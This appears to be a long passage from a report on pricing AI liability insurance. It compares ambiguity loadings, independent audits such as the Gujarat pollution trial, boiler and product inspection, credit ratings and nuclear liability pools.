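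Uncertainty multiplied the actuaries' price by nine and the underwriters' by about one and a half. This is odd because a warranty on components that all fail together is, like the underwriters' risk, a single event with a 1% probability. Part of the difference may come from how the quotes were averaged. For underwriters and reinsurers, Kunreuther and colleagues averaged the cover each respondent offered per dollar of premium, which gives very high quotes little weight. Quotes of $10,000 and $90,000 for $1 million of cover would average $18,000 by this method, compared with a simple average of $50,000. The groups also differed in profession and in the amount at stake. The surveys are good evidence that professionals charge more for uncertain probabilities, but they don't provide a standard loading for AI liability.

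Kunreuther and colleagues suggest that managers are cautious partly because an insolvency would damage their careers, a risk they cannot spread as shareholders can. Insurers may also add the loading for uncertainty more than once. The actuary recommends a premium to the underwriter, who may not know that it already includes a loading. If the actuary adds 25% and the underwriter then adds 54%, the buyer pays 93% more. Kunreuther and colleagues recommend that actuaries disclose their adjustments.

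### Vague advice and conflicting advice

An underwriter can be uncertain because the experts all give the same wide range, or because each gives a precise figure and the figures differ. Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011) tested whether insurers price these two situations differently in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?* They analysed online answers from 80 people at US insurance companies, nearly two-thirds of them actuaries. More than three-quarters had five years' experience or less in their job.

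The respondents set premiums for houses in an area where a fire, flood or hurricane could cause $100,000 of claims per house, using advice from two modelling firms. In the first version, both firms put the annual probability at 1%. In the second, both said that it was somewhere between 0.5% and 2%. In the third, one firm confidently said 0.5% and the other confidently said 2%. Each respondent priced three of the nine combinations, covering each hazard and each kind of advice once. These are the average one-year premiums (geometric means):

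| Hazard | Both firms say 1% | Both say 0.5–2% | One says 0.5%, the other 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | $1,137 | $1,614 | $1,479 |
| Flood | $1,342 | $1,620 | $1,758 |
| Hurricane | $1,369 | $1,549 | $1,765 |
| All three | $1,281 | $1,596 | $1,668 |

Premiums were on average 4.5% higher when experts gave conflicting advice than when they gave vague advice, a difference that could be due to chance. With conflicting advice, premiums were higher for floods and hurricanes, though neither difference was statistically significant, and significantly lower for fires. So there is no reliable evidence that a developer would pay a lower premium if two disagreeing experts agreed on a wide range instead. Agreement on a precise estimate, such as 1%, would help more, since premiums were about a fifth lower for a precise estimate than for a range.

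Cabantous and colleagues expected insurers to charge more when their advisers disagreed, because disagreement would make insurers doubt them. For fire, all the respondents considered both advisory firms competent when the firms agreed on an estimate of 1%, but only 60% did when the firms disagreed. Yet fire was the only hazard for which insurers charged less when the firms disagreed than when the estimate was vague. For hurricanes, disagreement hardly affected how competent the firms seemed, and about half of the respondents found it unusual for two firms to agree on a precise figure. People who price AI catastrophes will probably expect disagreement too.

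Most of the extra premium in this experiment may reflect a higher expected loss rather than an ambiguity loading. The 1% figure is the geometric mean of 0.5% and 2%, but an insurer that gives the two firms equal weight should use their simple average, 1.25%. Its expected loss then rises by 25%, from $1,000 to $1,250. Premiums rose by an average of 25% for vague advice and 30% for conflicting advice. Cabantous and colleagues tried to correct for this and still found a significant effect, but they used an expected loss of $1,125, which is too low for equal weights.

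The medians are better evidence of a true loading. The median premium was $1,000 with a known probability, exactly the expected loss, but $1,500 with vague advice and $1,925 with conflicting advice, which are 20% and 54% above the corrected expected loss. The same problem could affect the older surveys, which gave a best estimate and then mentioned wide disagreement. When the best estimate is 1%, the true probability can be much further above it than below it, so a careful underwriter might reasonably assume a higher average. The actuaries' ninefold increase is hard to explain this way.

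### From survey answers to market prices

People answering a survey don't lose customers by quoting too much. In a real market, the buyer of a small policy can take the lowest quote, which comes from the insurer that is least worried by the uncertainty or one that has underestimated the risk. This is why competition had a large effect on the price of satellite launch insurance. A developer that wants hundreds of millions of dollars of cover may need several insurers, and in that case the price has to be high enough for the more cautious ones too.

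Some insurers will not quote at all. In follow-up interviews, reinsurers told Kunreuther and colleagues that they would probably cover an unfamiliar risk, or one on which experts disagreed, for a higher price. But they tended to decline at any price if they thought they were missing an important fact or could not tell how good their information was. They also worried whether they could trust the underwriter who brought them the business. A developer that withholds its incident records may therefore be unable to buy cover, even if one with equally uncertain risks and open records can.

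How much an ambiguity loading raises a price also depends on how much of the price comes from expected loss. The $200 million layer in the previous section had an expected loss of $1.5 million and a capital charge of $16 million. A 50% ambiguity loading on the expected loss would raise the rate on line from 8.75% to about 9.1%, and the actuaries' ninefold increase would raise it to about 14.8%. These calculations assume that the loading and the capital charge are separate. The underwriters were told to leave out profit and investment return, but they still charged well above the expected loss when the probability was known, so they may have included some cost of capital.

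In practice, few insurers would cover leaks from underground tanks. US states set up funds to help tank owners meet their legal duty to show that they could pay for leaks. The funds' implied premiums were about a tenth of what commercial insurers would have charged, but taxes on gasoline distributors supported the funds, so the gap does not measure the ambiguity loading. Kunreuther and colleagues proposed that insurers require an inspection of each tank before selling cover. Testing a tank cost about $1,000, while a major leak could cost more than $1 million, but the insurer would depend on the inspector to report the results honestly.

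### The Gujarat audit trial

Since 1996, factories with a high potential for pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit an annual audit to the state's pollution control board. The factory chose and paid the auditor, who visited three times a year to measure air and water pollution. To prevent cheating, the rules barred an audit firm from working for the same factory for more than three years in a row and allowed the regulator to decertify firms for false reports. But factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while doing the work properly at a typical textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

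Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator over two years. They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a group with the following changes:

- The researchers chose each factory's auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
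- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked factories under the old arrangement, without warning the auditors. For airborne particles, auditors reported only 7% of these factories as above the legal limit, compared with 59% in the back-checks. Auditors reported 73% of factories at between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% in the back-checks. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

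The new arrangement reduced these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both arrangements at the same time reported higher pollution at the factories under the new one. The improvement therefore came from changing who chose, paid and checked the firms, not from attracting more honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at the factories again. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new arrangement. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate depends on a few very dirty factories under the old arrangement. Capping the top 1% of readings lowers it to 0.11, though the researchers give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

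The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from factories far above it. Honest reports changed behaviour at these factories because a bad report was likely to bring a severe penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the factory's utilities in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases below one and a half times the limit. An insurer that can offer only a 4% discount for halving the risk, as in the full-capital example in the previous section, would give a developer much less reason to respond to an honest audit.

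### Which changes mattered

Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks as a package, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other. Without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still win an auditor business even if a central fund paid. Random assignment would not help much if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements. Without back-checks, an auditor could collect the higher fee and continue to invent readings.

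Incentive pay began a year later, so there is some separate evidence of its effect. At the start of the second year, reported pollution in the new group jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the other factories and to the earlier trend. This is weaker evidence than random assignment would provide, because something else could have changed at the same time. Back-checks also seem to have mattered, since auditors who had recently been through one became more accurate even at factories under the old arrangement.

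Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment in 2015, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network to which the trial's four authors belong. 3ie, which helped fund the trial, says the revised rules cited the trial's results. Adoption shows that a government considered the arrangement practical, but it doesn't measure the effect again. In a grant report on Grantome, the researchers describe a less encouraging result from their companion study of government inspections, in which the regulator had to inspect and threaten many additional factories to get a few to clean up.

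### What an insurer can check again

The back-checks worked because a second engineer could measure the same pollutant at the same place soon after the auditor. Parts of an AI audit could be checked the same way. An insurer could pay a second team to repeat a sample of tests on the same version of a model, or to confirm that the developer's monitoring was switched on. It could also base the auditor's fee on how well the results matched. Assigning auditors at random would be harder because there are few frontier AI developers, while Gujarat had 34 to 42 audit firms working in the trial and hundreds of broadly similar factories. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning a client's business takes time and money.

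Nobody can check an auditor's estimate of the annual probability of a catastrophe against later outcomes in this way. If an auditor tells an insurer that each of six developers has a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of causing one, when the true figure is 1 in 100, there is a 74% chance that five years will pass without a catastrophe at any of them, assuming the risks are independent. A bonus for accuracy based on those five years would usually reward the auditor for an estimate that was ten times too low.

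## Inspectors, laboratories and certifiers in older industries

In Gujarat, auditors became more honest once someone other than the factory chose, paid and checked them. Insurers have faced the same conflict of interest for more than 150 years. Some employed the inspectors themselves, some funded an outside laboratory, and some relied on certificates that the insured company had bought. These arrangements differ in who pays the inspector and who loses money when the inspector misses a danger.

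### Hartford Steam Boiler

Boiler insurance grew out of boiler inspection. After a disastrous explosion in 1854, engineers and mill owners in Manchester formed an association that inspected members' boilers but paid nothing if one exploded. Another English company combined inspection with insurance in 1859, and the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company brought the combination to the United States in 1866. Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, written for the fiftieth anniversary of the American business, describes how the company set its prices.

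The founders had only the short record of the English companies to go on, so they estimated the cost of inspections and explosions mostly by judgement. They charged between 1% and 1.5% of the insured amount a year, depending on the steam pressure. A factory with two boilers and $4,000 of cover paid $40 a year at a pressure of 80 pounds. By 1913 the average rate had fallen below 1%.

About half of all premium income went on inspections. Fitch recommends a formula that charges $25 per boiler for inspection and other expenses, plus an adjustment for the inspector's travel. For losses, it adds $2 for every $1,000 of cover and another 10 cents per $1,000 for each boiler. A plant with three boilers and $20,000 of cover would therefore pay $121 before any travel adjustment, including only $46 for losses.

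The 10-cent charge was partly meant to cover catastrophes, such as the 1905 explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, which killed 58 people and destroyed about $250,000 of property. Fitch thought nobody could estimate how often these would happen or what they would cost, and that the best protection was good inspection. For decades insurers could be vague about catastrophes because they covered only about $5,000 per boiler. By the time Fitch wrote, some policies covered several hundred thousand dollars, and insurers were passing more of the risk to reinsurers.

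Hartford employed the inspectors and paid the claim when they missed a dangerous defect. The factory owner also wanted an accurate inspection, because an explosion would wreck his factory and the policy might not cover all the damage.

### What reduced boiler explosions

Inspectors found almost 1.7 million defects in the ten years to 1915 and classed about 11% of them as dangerous, according to figures Fitch took from Hartford's magazine. Some of the defects would presumably have caused explosions, but nobody knows how many.

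National figures show no obvious benefit from inspection. When Hartford was founded, boilers exploded roughly 90 times a year. Hartford counted 170 explosions in 1880, which killed 259 people, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. The engineering handbook *Steam* gives 198 explosions for 1887 and puts the ten-year average at about the same level as in those two years. These counts include boilers that Hartford never inspected, and they may have become more complete over time. The number of boilers was also growing, so the risk per boiler could have fallen even as total explosions rose.

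Hartford's own early record looks better but covers very little time. Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance*, from 1869, quotes a company report that only one of its 2,500 boilers had been damaged that month, and only slightly. One month of operation for 2,500 boilers amounts to about 208 boiler-years without an explosion. By the 3/n rule, this is consistent with an annual explosion risk of up to 1.4% per boiler.

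Explosions also fell where insurers had little involvement. Locomotive boilers exploded often, and railway companies mostly did not insure them. After the federal Interstate Commerce Commission began to regulate the boilers' design, construction and inspection, Fitch saw a noticeable decrease in explosions within a few years.

Steamboats are a better test because Congress changed the inspection rules more than once. Under an 1838 law, district judges appointed inspectors, who could not have a financial interest in building steamboats. But most people who understood boilers had such an interest, so judges appointed some inspectors with doubtful qualifications, according to *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026). The law also left each inspector to decide what "safe" meant. An 1852 law specified boiler materials, required pressure tests and introduced licences for engineers.

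*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* compares explosions and deaths with the amount of steamboat traffic. The 1852 steamboat safety law sharply reduced explosions at first, unlike the 1838 law. But travel had been getting steadily safer per passenger-mile from the beginning, and the study suggests that federal research on boilers may have improved safety more than the rules did. The 1852 rules depended on local enforcement. In 1865 the *Sultana* exploded with a badly repaired boiler and far too many passengers, killing more than 1,700 people. Congress created a central inspection service with uniform qualifications for inspectors in 1871.

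Even a competent inspector with every reason to be careful can miss a flaw. American Machinist reported that a well-made, well-kept boiler with no visible sign of danger exploded and killed a Hartford inspector who had been in the boiler room for less than five minutes. Cracks in the overlapping seams of old boilers were especially hard to find. Farm Collector, a magazine for owners of antique machinery, says the only reliable ways to detect them are to X-ray the seam or cut into it. The American engineering code bans boilers of this type from high-pressure use once they are more than 20 years old, whether or not anyone has found a crack.

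Hartford's inspections probably prevented many explosions, but the locomotive and steamboat records suggest that public rules and better engineering also prevented many. Supporters of insurance often claim more than this record shows. *Outsourcing Regulation* argues that insurers collect some safety information better than governments do and could sometimes regulate better too. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* calls insurance "one of the most effective safety regulators the United States has" and traces that role back to steam power.

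### Underwriters Laboratories

Fire insurers had little experience of electricity and considered refusing to cover the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago. *Engineering Progress* (2016), the authorised history of Underwriters Laboratories (UL), describes how local insurers brought in William Merrill, a young electrical engineer, to inspect the wiring and exhibits, and sold the cover partly because of his work. In 1894 Merrill founded a testing bureau, which later became UL, with money from fire insurers and some electrical manufacturers. The bureau carried out 75 tests in 1895 on a budget of $3,000.

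A factory could submit one good sample and then sell something worse, so in 1906 UL introduced a label for products that it kept checking after the first test. Its inspectors visited the factory, and councils of outside experts reviewed its engineers' findings. Many council members were insurance underwriters, and none was allowed to have a business interest in the outcome.

In 1917 UL separated financially from the fire insurers' national board and began to rely on manufacturers' fees. This gave it a possible reason to be lenient, but three things reduced this incentive. Manufacturers paid whether or not a product passed, and only about half of the products did. UL refused to advise manufacturers on how to fix products that failed, though they could change the product and pay for another test. Insurers kept much of their influence after they stopped paying, since they still sat on the councils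 and a manager at a fire insurance company chaired UL's board from 1921 to 1938.

UL issued about 50 million labels in 1915 and was issuing 50 million a month by 1923. This growth is good evidence that manufacturers valued the label, but not of how many fires UL prevented. Trout and colleagues give a more recent example, a device that cuts the power when it detects dangerous electrical arcing. UL published a standard for it in 1996, and the US electrical code began to require it in 1999. Residential fires involving electrical failure fell 27%, from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019. Some of this decline must have other causes, because most existing homes did not have to install the device.

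UL's first official test shows a different weakness. Merrill tested an asbestos paper and found it fireproof but unsuitable as electrical insulation. UL acknowledges that its work, along with that of other fire experts, helped make asbestos popular in homes and schools. People later died from inhaling it. The test was accurate about fire, which the insurers paid for, but they had no financial reason to look for lung disease. An AI insurer could leave a similar gap if its policy covered data breaches but excluded physical harm, because it would save money only by preventing breaches.

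### From inspection to premium

A UL label shows only that a product passed. To charge different prices, an insurer needs to know how much safer one risk is than another. US property insurers get this information partly from two rating schedules run by the Insurance Services Office, part of the data firm Verisk.

The Fire Suppression Rating Schedule scores a community's ability to fight fires from 0 to 105.5, with up to 10 points for emergency communications, 50 for the fire department, 40 for the water supply and 5.5 for prevention work. The office converts the total into a class from 1 (best) to 10, and insurers can charge less for houses in towns with better classes. The office's Building Code Effectiveness Grading Schedule uses more than 1,200 data points to score how well a community adopts and enforces up-to-date building codes, according to Trout and colleagues.

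Suppose a town of 20,000 homes hires more firefighters and moves up a class, and insurers respond by cutting the fire part of each premium from $300 to $270. Homeowners together save $600,000 a year, which the town can compare with the firefighters' wages. But the savings go to homeowners rather than the town government, which may have to raise taxes to pay those wages.

Insurers fund the schedules and pay the fire claims, so they want the scores to be accurate. They can check whether towns with better scores have smaller losses, because house fires happen every day. Trout and colleagues support the schedules with a finding that updated building codes save $11 for every $1 they cost. This finding supports the codes but doesn't show how many towns adopted them because of a rating.

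One proposal is a similar score for AI agents, based on safeguards, monitoring, stress tests and the company's management. An insurer could produce one quickly, but would still have to decide how much each point should change the premium. Fire insurers can estimate this from claims, while insurers covering AI catastrophes would at first have to rely on judgement.

### Crash tests

Car insurers, rather than carmakers, fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests cars and publishes the ratings. The institute can check its tests against real crashes. Two of its researchers, Teoh and Lund, reported in 2011 that drivers whose cars were hit on the driver's side were about 70% less likely to die in cars with the institute's best side-impact rating than in cars with its worst. They adjusted for factors such as the driver's age and the car's weight, but people who choose safer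 cars may differ in ways these adjustments miss.

But insurers had been paying for crashes for decades before the institute began its rating programme in 1995. *Public Risks* (2022), by the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, argues that they bore the cost of carmakers' unsafe designs and of lawmakers' failure to require safer ones. An insurer has no contract with the carmaker. If one insurer had paid for crash research alone, its competitors would also have benefited, and all of them could cover higher claims by raising premiums. *The Dark Side of Insurance* adds that an insurer gains in the short term when its own customers become safer, but the industry as a whole needs risk to continue. Losses gave car insurers a reason to fund honest tests, but they needed a shared organisation to do it.

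### Ships and bonds

In the 1760s, London marine insurers began to publish a register that graded the condition of ships. Shipowners thought the grades were unfair and started their own register in 1799. The two merged in 1834 to form Lloyd's Register, which charged shipowners for surveys. Shipowners still usually pay classification societies such as Lloyd's Register, which write technical rules, approve ship designs and survey ships regularly. Insurers commonly require a ship to keep its certificate, or "class", as a condition of cover.

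An owner who faces expensive repairs has a reason to look for a more lenient society. In response, the larger societies agreed not to take over a ship from one another until its owner has dealt with any outstanding repairs. Governments also inspect foreign ships in port and detain the unsafe ones, and European port authorities publish results for each society. These checks resemble the repeat measurements in Gujarat, though port inspectors usually see much less of the ship than a surveyor in dry dock. Courts have occasionally made a society pay for a mistake. The tanker *Erika* broke up off Brittany in 1999 with a valid certificate from the Italian society RINA, and France's highest court upheld RINA's liability in 2012.

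Credit rating agencies, which grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, made a similar change in who paid them. Until the early 1970s they mainly sold their ratings to investors, then began charging the bonds' issuers. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) used the gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* While only Moody's charged issuers, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's did. After Standard & Poor's switched too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase came in bonds where leniency was worth most, those with higher expected fees or weaker credit.

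This is stronger evidence than the failure of many mortgage bonds in 2008, because a rating can be badly wrong without being dishonest. Agencies also underestimated how far house prices could fall across the whole country at once, an accumulation problem that would have misled an honest analyst too. Competition seems to have made ratings worse as well. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting default. Other changes over the same years could explain this, but it is what one would expect if issuers were shopping for the best rating.

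### Does it matter who pays for mistakes?

Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, uses several of these cases to argue against letting AI developers choose and pay licensed verifiers. Weil, a law professor who also contributed to Trout and colleagues' report, thinks certifiers stay honest when they answer to someone who pays for their mistakes, as UL did when fire insurers funded it. He argues that UL still works now that manufacturers pay because the buyers of an appliance are usually the people it might hurt, so they insist on rigorous testing. Frontier AI can harm people who never bought it, so he wants an insurer with its own money at stake to assess each developer.

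| Case | Who paid the assessor | Who lost money from a missed danger | Fit with Weil's argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hartford Steam Boiler | The insurer | Insurer and factory owner | Good, but the effect on explosions is uncertain |
| UL before 1917 | Fire insurers and manufacturers | Fire insurers and property owners | Good for fire, poor for asbestos |
| UL after 1917 | Manufacturers | Buyers and their insurers | Good, but insurers kept some control |
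| Fire and building schedules | Insurers | Insurers and property owners | Good |
| Highway safety institute | Car insurers | Car insurers and crash victims | Good, after a long delay |
| Ship classification | Shipowners | Insurers, shipowners and coastal communities | Mixed |
| Credit ratings before 2008 | Bond issuers | Investors | Good on who pays, poor on buyers |
| Bond insurers before 2008 | The insurers | The insurers | Poor |

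Credit ratings are a problem for his explanation of UL. Appliance buyers supposedly insist on rigorous tests, but bond investors did not effectively insist on rigorous ratings, even though in both cases the seller pays for the assessment and the buyer suffers if it is wrong. One likely reason is that financial regulations let some investors hold riskier bonds, or hold less capital against them, if the rating was high enough, so a generous rating could benefit the buyer as well as the seller.

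UL's results were also easier to check than credit ratings, because a second laboratory could burn the same product, while nobody could test a mortgage bond's rating until house prices fell. UL tested many products for many manufacturers, so it could afford to lose one client. Few shoppers can judge an electrical test, but according to Trout and colleagues, retailers and insurers look for the UL mark, and electrical codes require certification for some products. These organisations may have done more than shoppers to keep UL honest.

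Bond insurers show that an insurer can misjudge a risk even when its own money is at stake. Ambac and MBIA guaranteed payments on mortgage bonds, and the insurance group AIG sold similar protection. All three badly underestimated the risk, even though they would have to pay if they were wrong. AIG needed a government rescue in 2008, and Ambac filed for bankruptcy in 2010. Weil concedes that an insurer has little more reason than a paid auditor to worry about an extreme catastrophe, because the loss would exceed what the insurer could pay. He would require insurers to disclose their assessments and would make them liable for false ones.

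He also says that good verification requires bearing the risk, but the Gujarat trial is evidence against that, because auditors there became more accurate without having to pay for any pollution they missed. An insurer's financial stake is most useful where repeat measurements can't settle the question, as with an estimate of how likely a disaster is, though mistakes in those cases can also take the longest to cost the insurer money.

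### Survivors and small losses

Much of the history of Hartford and UL comes from the organisations themselves, and both survived. Hartford's first specialist American competitor, founded in 1883, had what Fitch calls a "brief and somewhat erratic career", but he doesn't explain why it closed. If it failed because it inspected too little, that would support the case for inspection, but the lesson from Hartford would be much weaker if its competitor inspected just as carefully and still failed. Insurers that tried to employ inspectors and gave up are even less likely to have left a history.

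Boiler insurers and fire insurers also had frequent losses to learn from. Suppose a new inspection method would cut boiler explosions by a fifth, from an average of 170 a year to 136, while the number of boilers stayed the same. That difference is about twice the random variation expected between the two totals, so comparing one year before the change with one year after would fairly indicate that the method worked. For a disaster that happens once a decade on average, the same comparison would need 1,700 years before the change and 1,700 after it. Insurers that inspect nuclear reactors have faced a problem much closer to this second case.

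## Nuclear liability insurance

Nuclear insurers had to set prices before any commercial reactor had suffered a major accident. In the 1950s the US government wanted power companies to build reactors, but Trout says most refused to do so without affordable insurance. An accident could also cost far more than any one insurer would risk on a single customer. In 1956 a group of insurers formed American Nuclear Insurers, an underwriting pool whose members share policies. *Insurance and the public–private management of risk* (Gudgel, 2023) traces how the federal government, insurers and power companies then developed nuclear cover together, starting with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957.

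### The Price-Anderson Act

According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, Congress wanted to bring private companies into nuclear power by relieving them of possibly enormous liabilities, and to make sure there would be money to compensate the public.

The Act requires the owner of a reactor to have liability cover. For a large reactor, it sets the amount at the most that private insurers will sell (text on OpenJurist), so the insurers in effect decide how much an owner must buy. The Act also channels claims to the operator's cover, even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident. Other American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents. Insurers therefore know which policies could produce a claim and don't have to worry about silent coverage.

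The Act also limits what the industry has to pay. In the early decades the limit was $560 million per accident, and the government promised to pay whatever part of that private insurers did not cover. A 1975 amendment moved most of the government's share to the operators through a retrospective charge, which they pay only if an accident costs more than their private insurance covers. By 1981, private insurers covered the first $160 million. The operators of about 70 reactors would owe up to $5 million per reactor, or another $350 million, and the government covered only the last $50 million.

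The amounts are now much larger. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives these figures for 2025:

| Source of money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Private insurance for the site | $500 million |
| Retrospective charge of up to about $158 million on each of 95 reactors | About $15 billion |
| Extra charge of up to 5% if the first two are not enough | About $750 million |

If an accident caused $3 billion of damage, the private policy would pay $500 million and the owners would share the other $2.5 billion, at about $26 million per reactor. Together, the policy and the owners would pay at most a little over $16 billion. Above that, Congress has promised only to consider whether victims need more help.

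The biggest test so far was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, when private insurers had $140 million of cover available. The insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses, paid lost wages to more than 600 people and families, and later settled a class action for economic losses. By the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003, they had spent about $71 million on claims and legal costs, compared with the total of about $78 million they had forecast in 1981. Like AIR's estimate for Hurricane Andrew, that forecast is evidence of skill at estimating the cost of a disaster, not its probability.

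### How the pool prices a site

The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025. For $500 million of cover, that is a rate on line of 0.22%, compared with 8.75% in the earlier example of a $200 million layer. If the pool had to hold the full $500 million for each site and earn 8% on it, that return alone would add $40 million a year to each site's premium. The pool can charge far less because accidents at different sites are largely independent and each member carries only a small share.

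The base premium depends mainly on where the reactor is and how big it is. A 1974 description of the pool's method lists local population density and property values and the reactor's thermal capacity as the main reasons premiums differ. In 1981 the premiums ranged from $273,000 to $750,000. These factors mostly affect how much an accident would cost, and depend little on how well the operator runs the plant.

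The pool sends engineers to inspect the site and judge the operator. Their inspections produce an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to the base premium. Trout reports an earlier finding by Gudgel that this factor correlates with the regulator's reports on each plant and with a usually private safety index from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body.

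The match with the private index is useful evidence that the pool's engineers' assessments reflect how well a plant is run. The match with the regulator's reports is weaker evidence, because the engineers may have read those reports first. Neither match shows whether the surcharge is the right size. The pool would have to compare accident rates at plants with high and low factors to check that, and there have been far too few accidents to do so.

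The surcharge probably gives operators little extra reason to be careful. On a $1.1 million premium, even a 40% difference is only $440,000 a year. A 1,000-megawatt reactor selling power at $40 per megawatt-hour earns more than twice that in a day. Operators also have much more to lose from an accident. By 1981, engineers expected the cleanup inside the Three Mile Island plant to cost well over $1 billion, many times what the insurers eventually paid to people outside it.

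### The 1 in 400 estimate

Trout considers nuclear insurance a success in pricing a rare catastrophe, partly because of a comparison between insurers and government experts that the original documents don't support. The government-commissioned Rasmussen Report estimated in 1975 that a reactor's core would melt once in 20,000 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). Trout says a 1981 study of premiums found that insurers expected a serious accident about once in 400 reactor-years, and that a 1992 review of accident data proved the insurers more accurate. If the comparison were correct, it would be some of the best evidence that insurers can price a catastrophe with almost no loss history, which Trout's employer must also do to sell AI insurance.

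Chernick, Fairley and colleagues (1981), in *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool*, wanted to price a new kind of policy that would pay to clean up and dismantle a reactor after an accident. They had only one such accident to learn from, so they also used the premiums for existing nuclear policies to estimate how often large claims occur. The average annual liability premium was $380,000 per reactor. They took off 30% for expenses, which left $266,000 for losses, almost all of it for large claims. They assumed a large claim could cost anything from $25 million to $160 million, with an average of $73 million to $93 million. Dividing $266,000 by those averages gives one large claim every 275 to 350 reactor-years.

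They then adjusted for differences between plants, interest on the premiums, and the pool's refund of the unused part of each premium after ten years. They did similar calculations for policies that covered damage to the reactor and the cost of buying replacement electricity. Their overall figure for the commercial insurers was about 1 in 400, with a range from 1 in 750 to 1 in 200. The next table compares the main estimates in their report, which are for quite different events.

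| Basis of the estimate | Frequency per reactor-year | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Rasmussen Report, 1975 | 1 in 20,000 | Core melts |
| Commercial liability premiums, 1981 | 1 in 571 to 1 in 219 | Liability claims of $25 million or more |
| Commercial property premiums, 1981 | 1 in 622 to 1 in 307 | Damage that uses up a $300 million policy |
| Replacement-power premiums, 1981 | 1 in 757 to 1 in 64 | Outages that use up a $156 million policy |
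| Accident record to February 1981 | 1 in 517 | Accidents that permanently closed a light-water reactor |

The Rasmussen Report predicted that most core melts would cause less than $1 million of damage to other people's property, so most would not lead to large liability claims. An accident without a core melt could also lead to a large claim, for example if thousands of people had to leave home. Chernick and colleagues say the estimates are "not strictly comparable". Possible reasons they give for the gap include bias in the Rasmussen estimates and errors in their own model of premiums. The gap is still large, because a liability premium based on 1 in 20,000 would have been about $12,700, a thirtieth of what insurers charged.

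### Foresight or hindsight

Chernick and colleagues used premiums from 1981, two years after the Three Mile Island accident. By then, American light-water reactors, the usual commercial type, had run for 517 reactor-years, or 416 excluding the nine smallest and oldest reactors, with one such accident. An underwriter could have reached a figure close to 1 in 400 just by dividing one accident by the reactor-years so far.

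Chernick and colleagues took their $25 million minimum from a Three Mile Island settlement. They attributed 99% of expected losses to large claims because all other reactor liability claims had cost less than $350,000 in total.

The one estimate from before the Three Mile Island accident dates from 1973, when Denenberg inferred a frequency of 1 in 1,700 from the price of the last $1 million of liability cover. Insurers were therefore already charging much more than the Rasmussen figure would later have justified. The accident can't show whether 1 in 1,700 was right, because that layer pays only if a claim uses up the whole policy, and Three Mile Island used about half.

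A high premium may also include a charge for bearing risk on top of expected losses. Chernick and colleagues assumed no such charge, reasoning that even a total loss would have cost the leading American insurers only about 4% of their 1980 profits. But the reinsurers surveyed by Kunreuther and colleagues did charge extra for ambiguity. If nuclear insurers added 50%, the 1981 premiums imply an accident probability of about 1 in 600 instead of 1 in 400.

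A capital charge could matter more. Suppose the pool held $160 million to back its liability policies and needed to earn 8% on it. Split among 70 reactors, the charge would be $183,000 each, leaving only $83,000 of the average premium for losses. The implied accident frequency would then be about 1 in 1,300, or 1 in 1,900 with the 50% ambiguity loading as well. The same premium is therefore consistent with very different beliefs about how often accidents happen.

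The later record of American reactors is evidence against 1 in 400 per reactor-year as a forecast. Chernick and colleagues calculated that even at 1 in 500, the industry had only an 8% chance of getting through the next ten years without a major accident, and it did. Since 1981, American power reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another core melt. At 1 in 400, about ten accidents would be expected. By the 3/n rule, the true rate over this period was probably below about 1 in 1,300.

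Premiums hardly changed in response. The average rate on line for a single reactor was 0.24% in 1981 and 0.22% in 2025. Refunds may have reduced the real price, and insurers may now expect a large claim to use up more of the policy. But if premiums mainly reflected how often accidents happened, they should have fallen much further.

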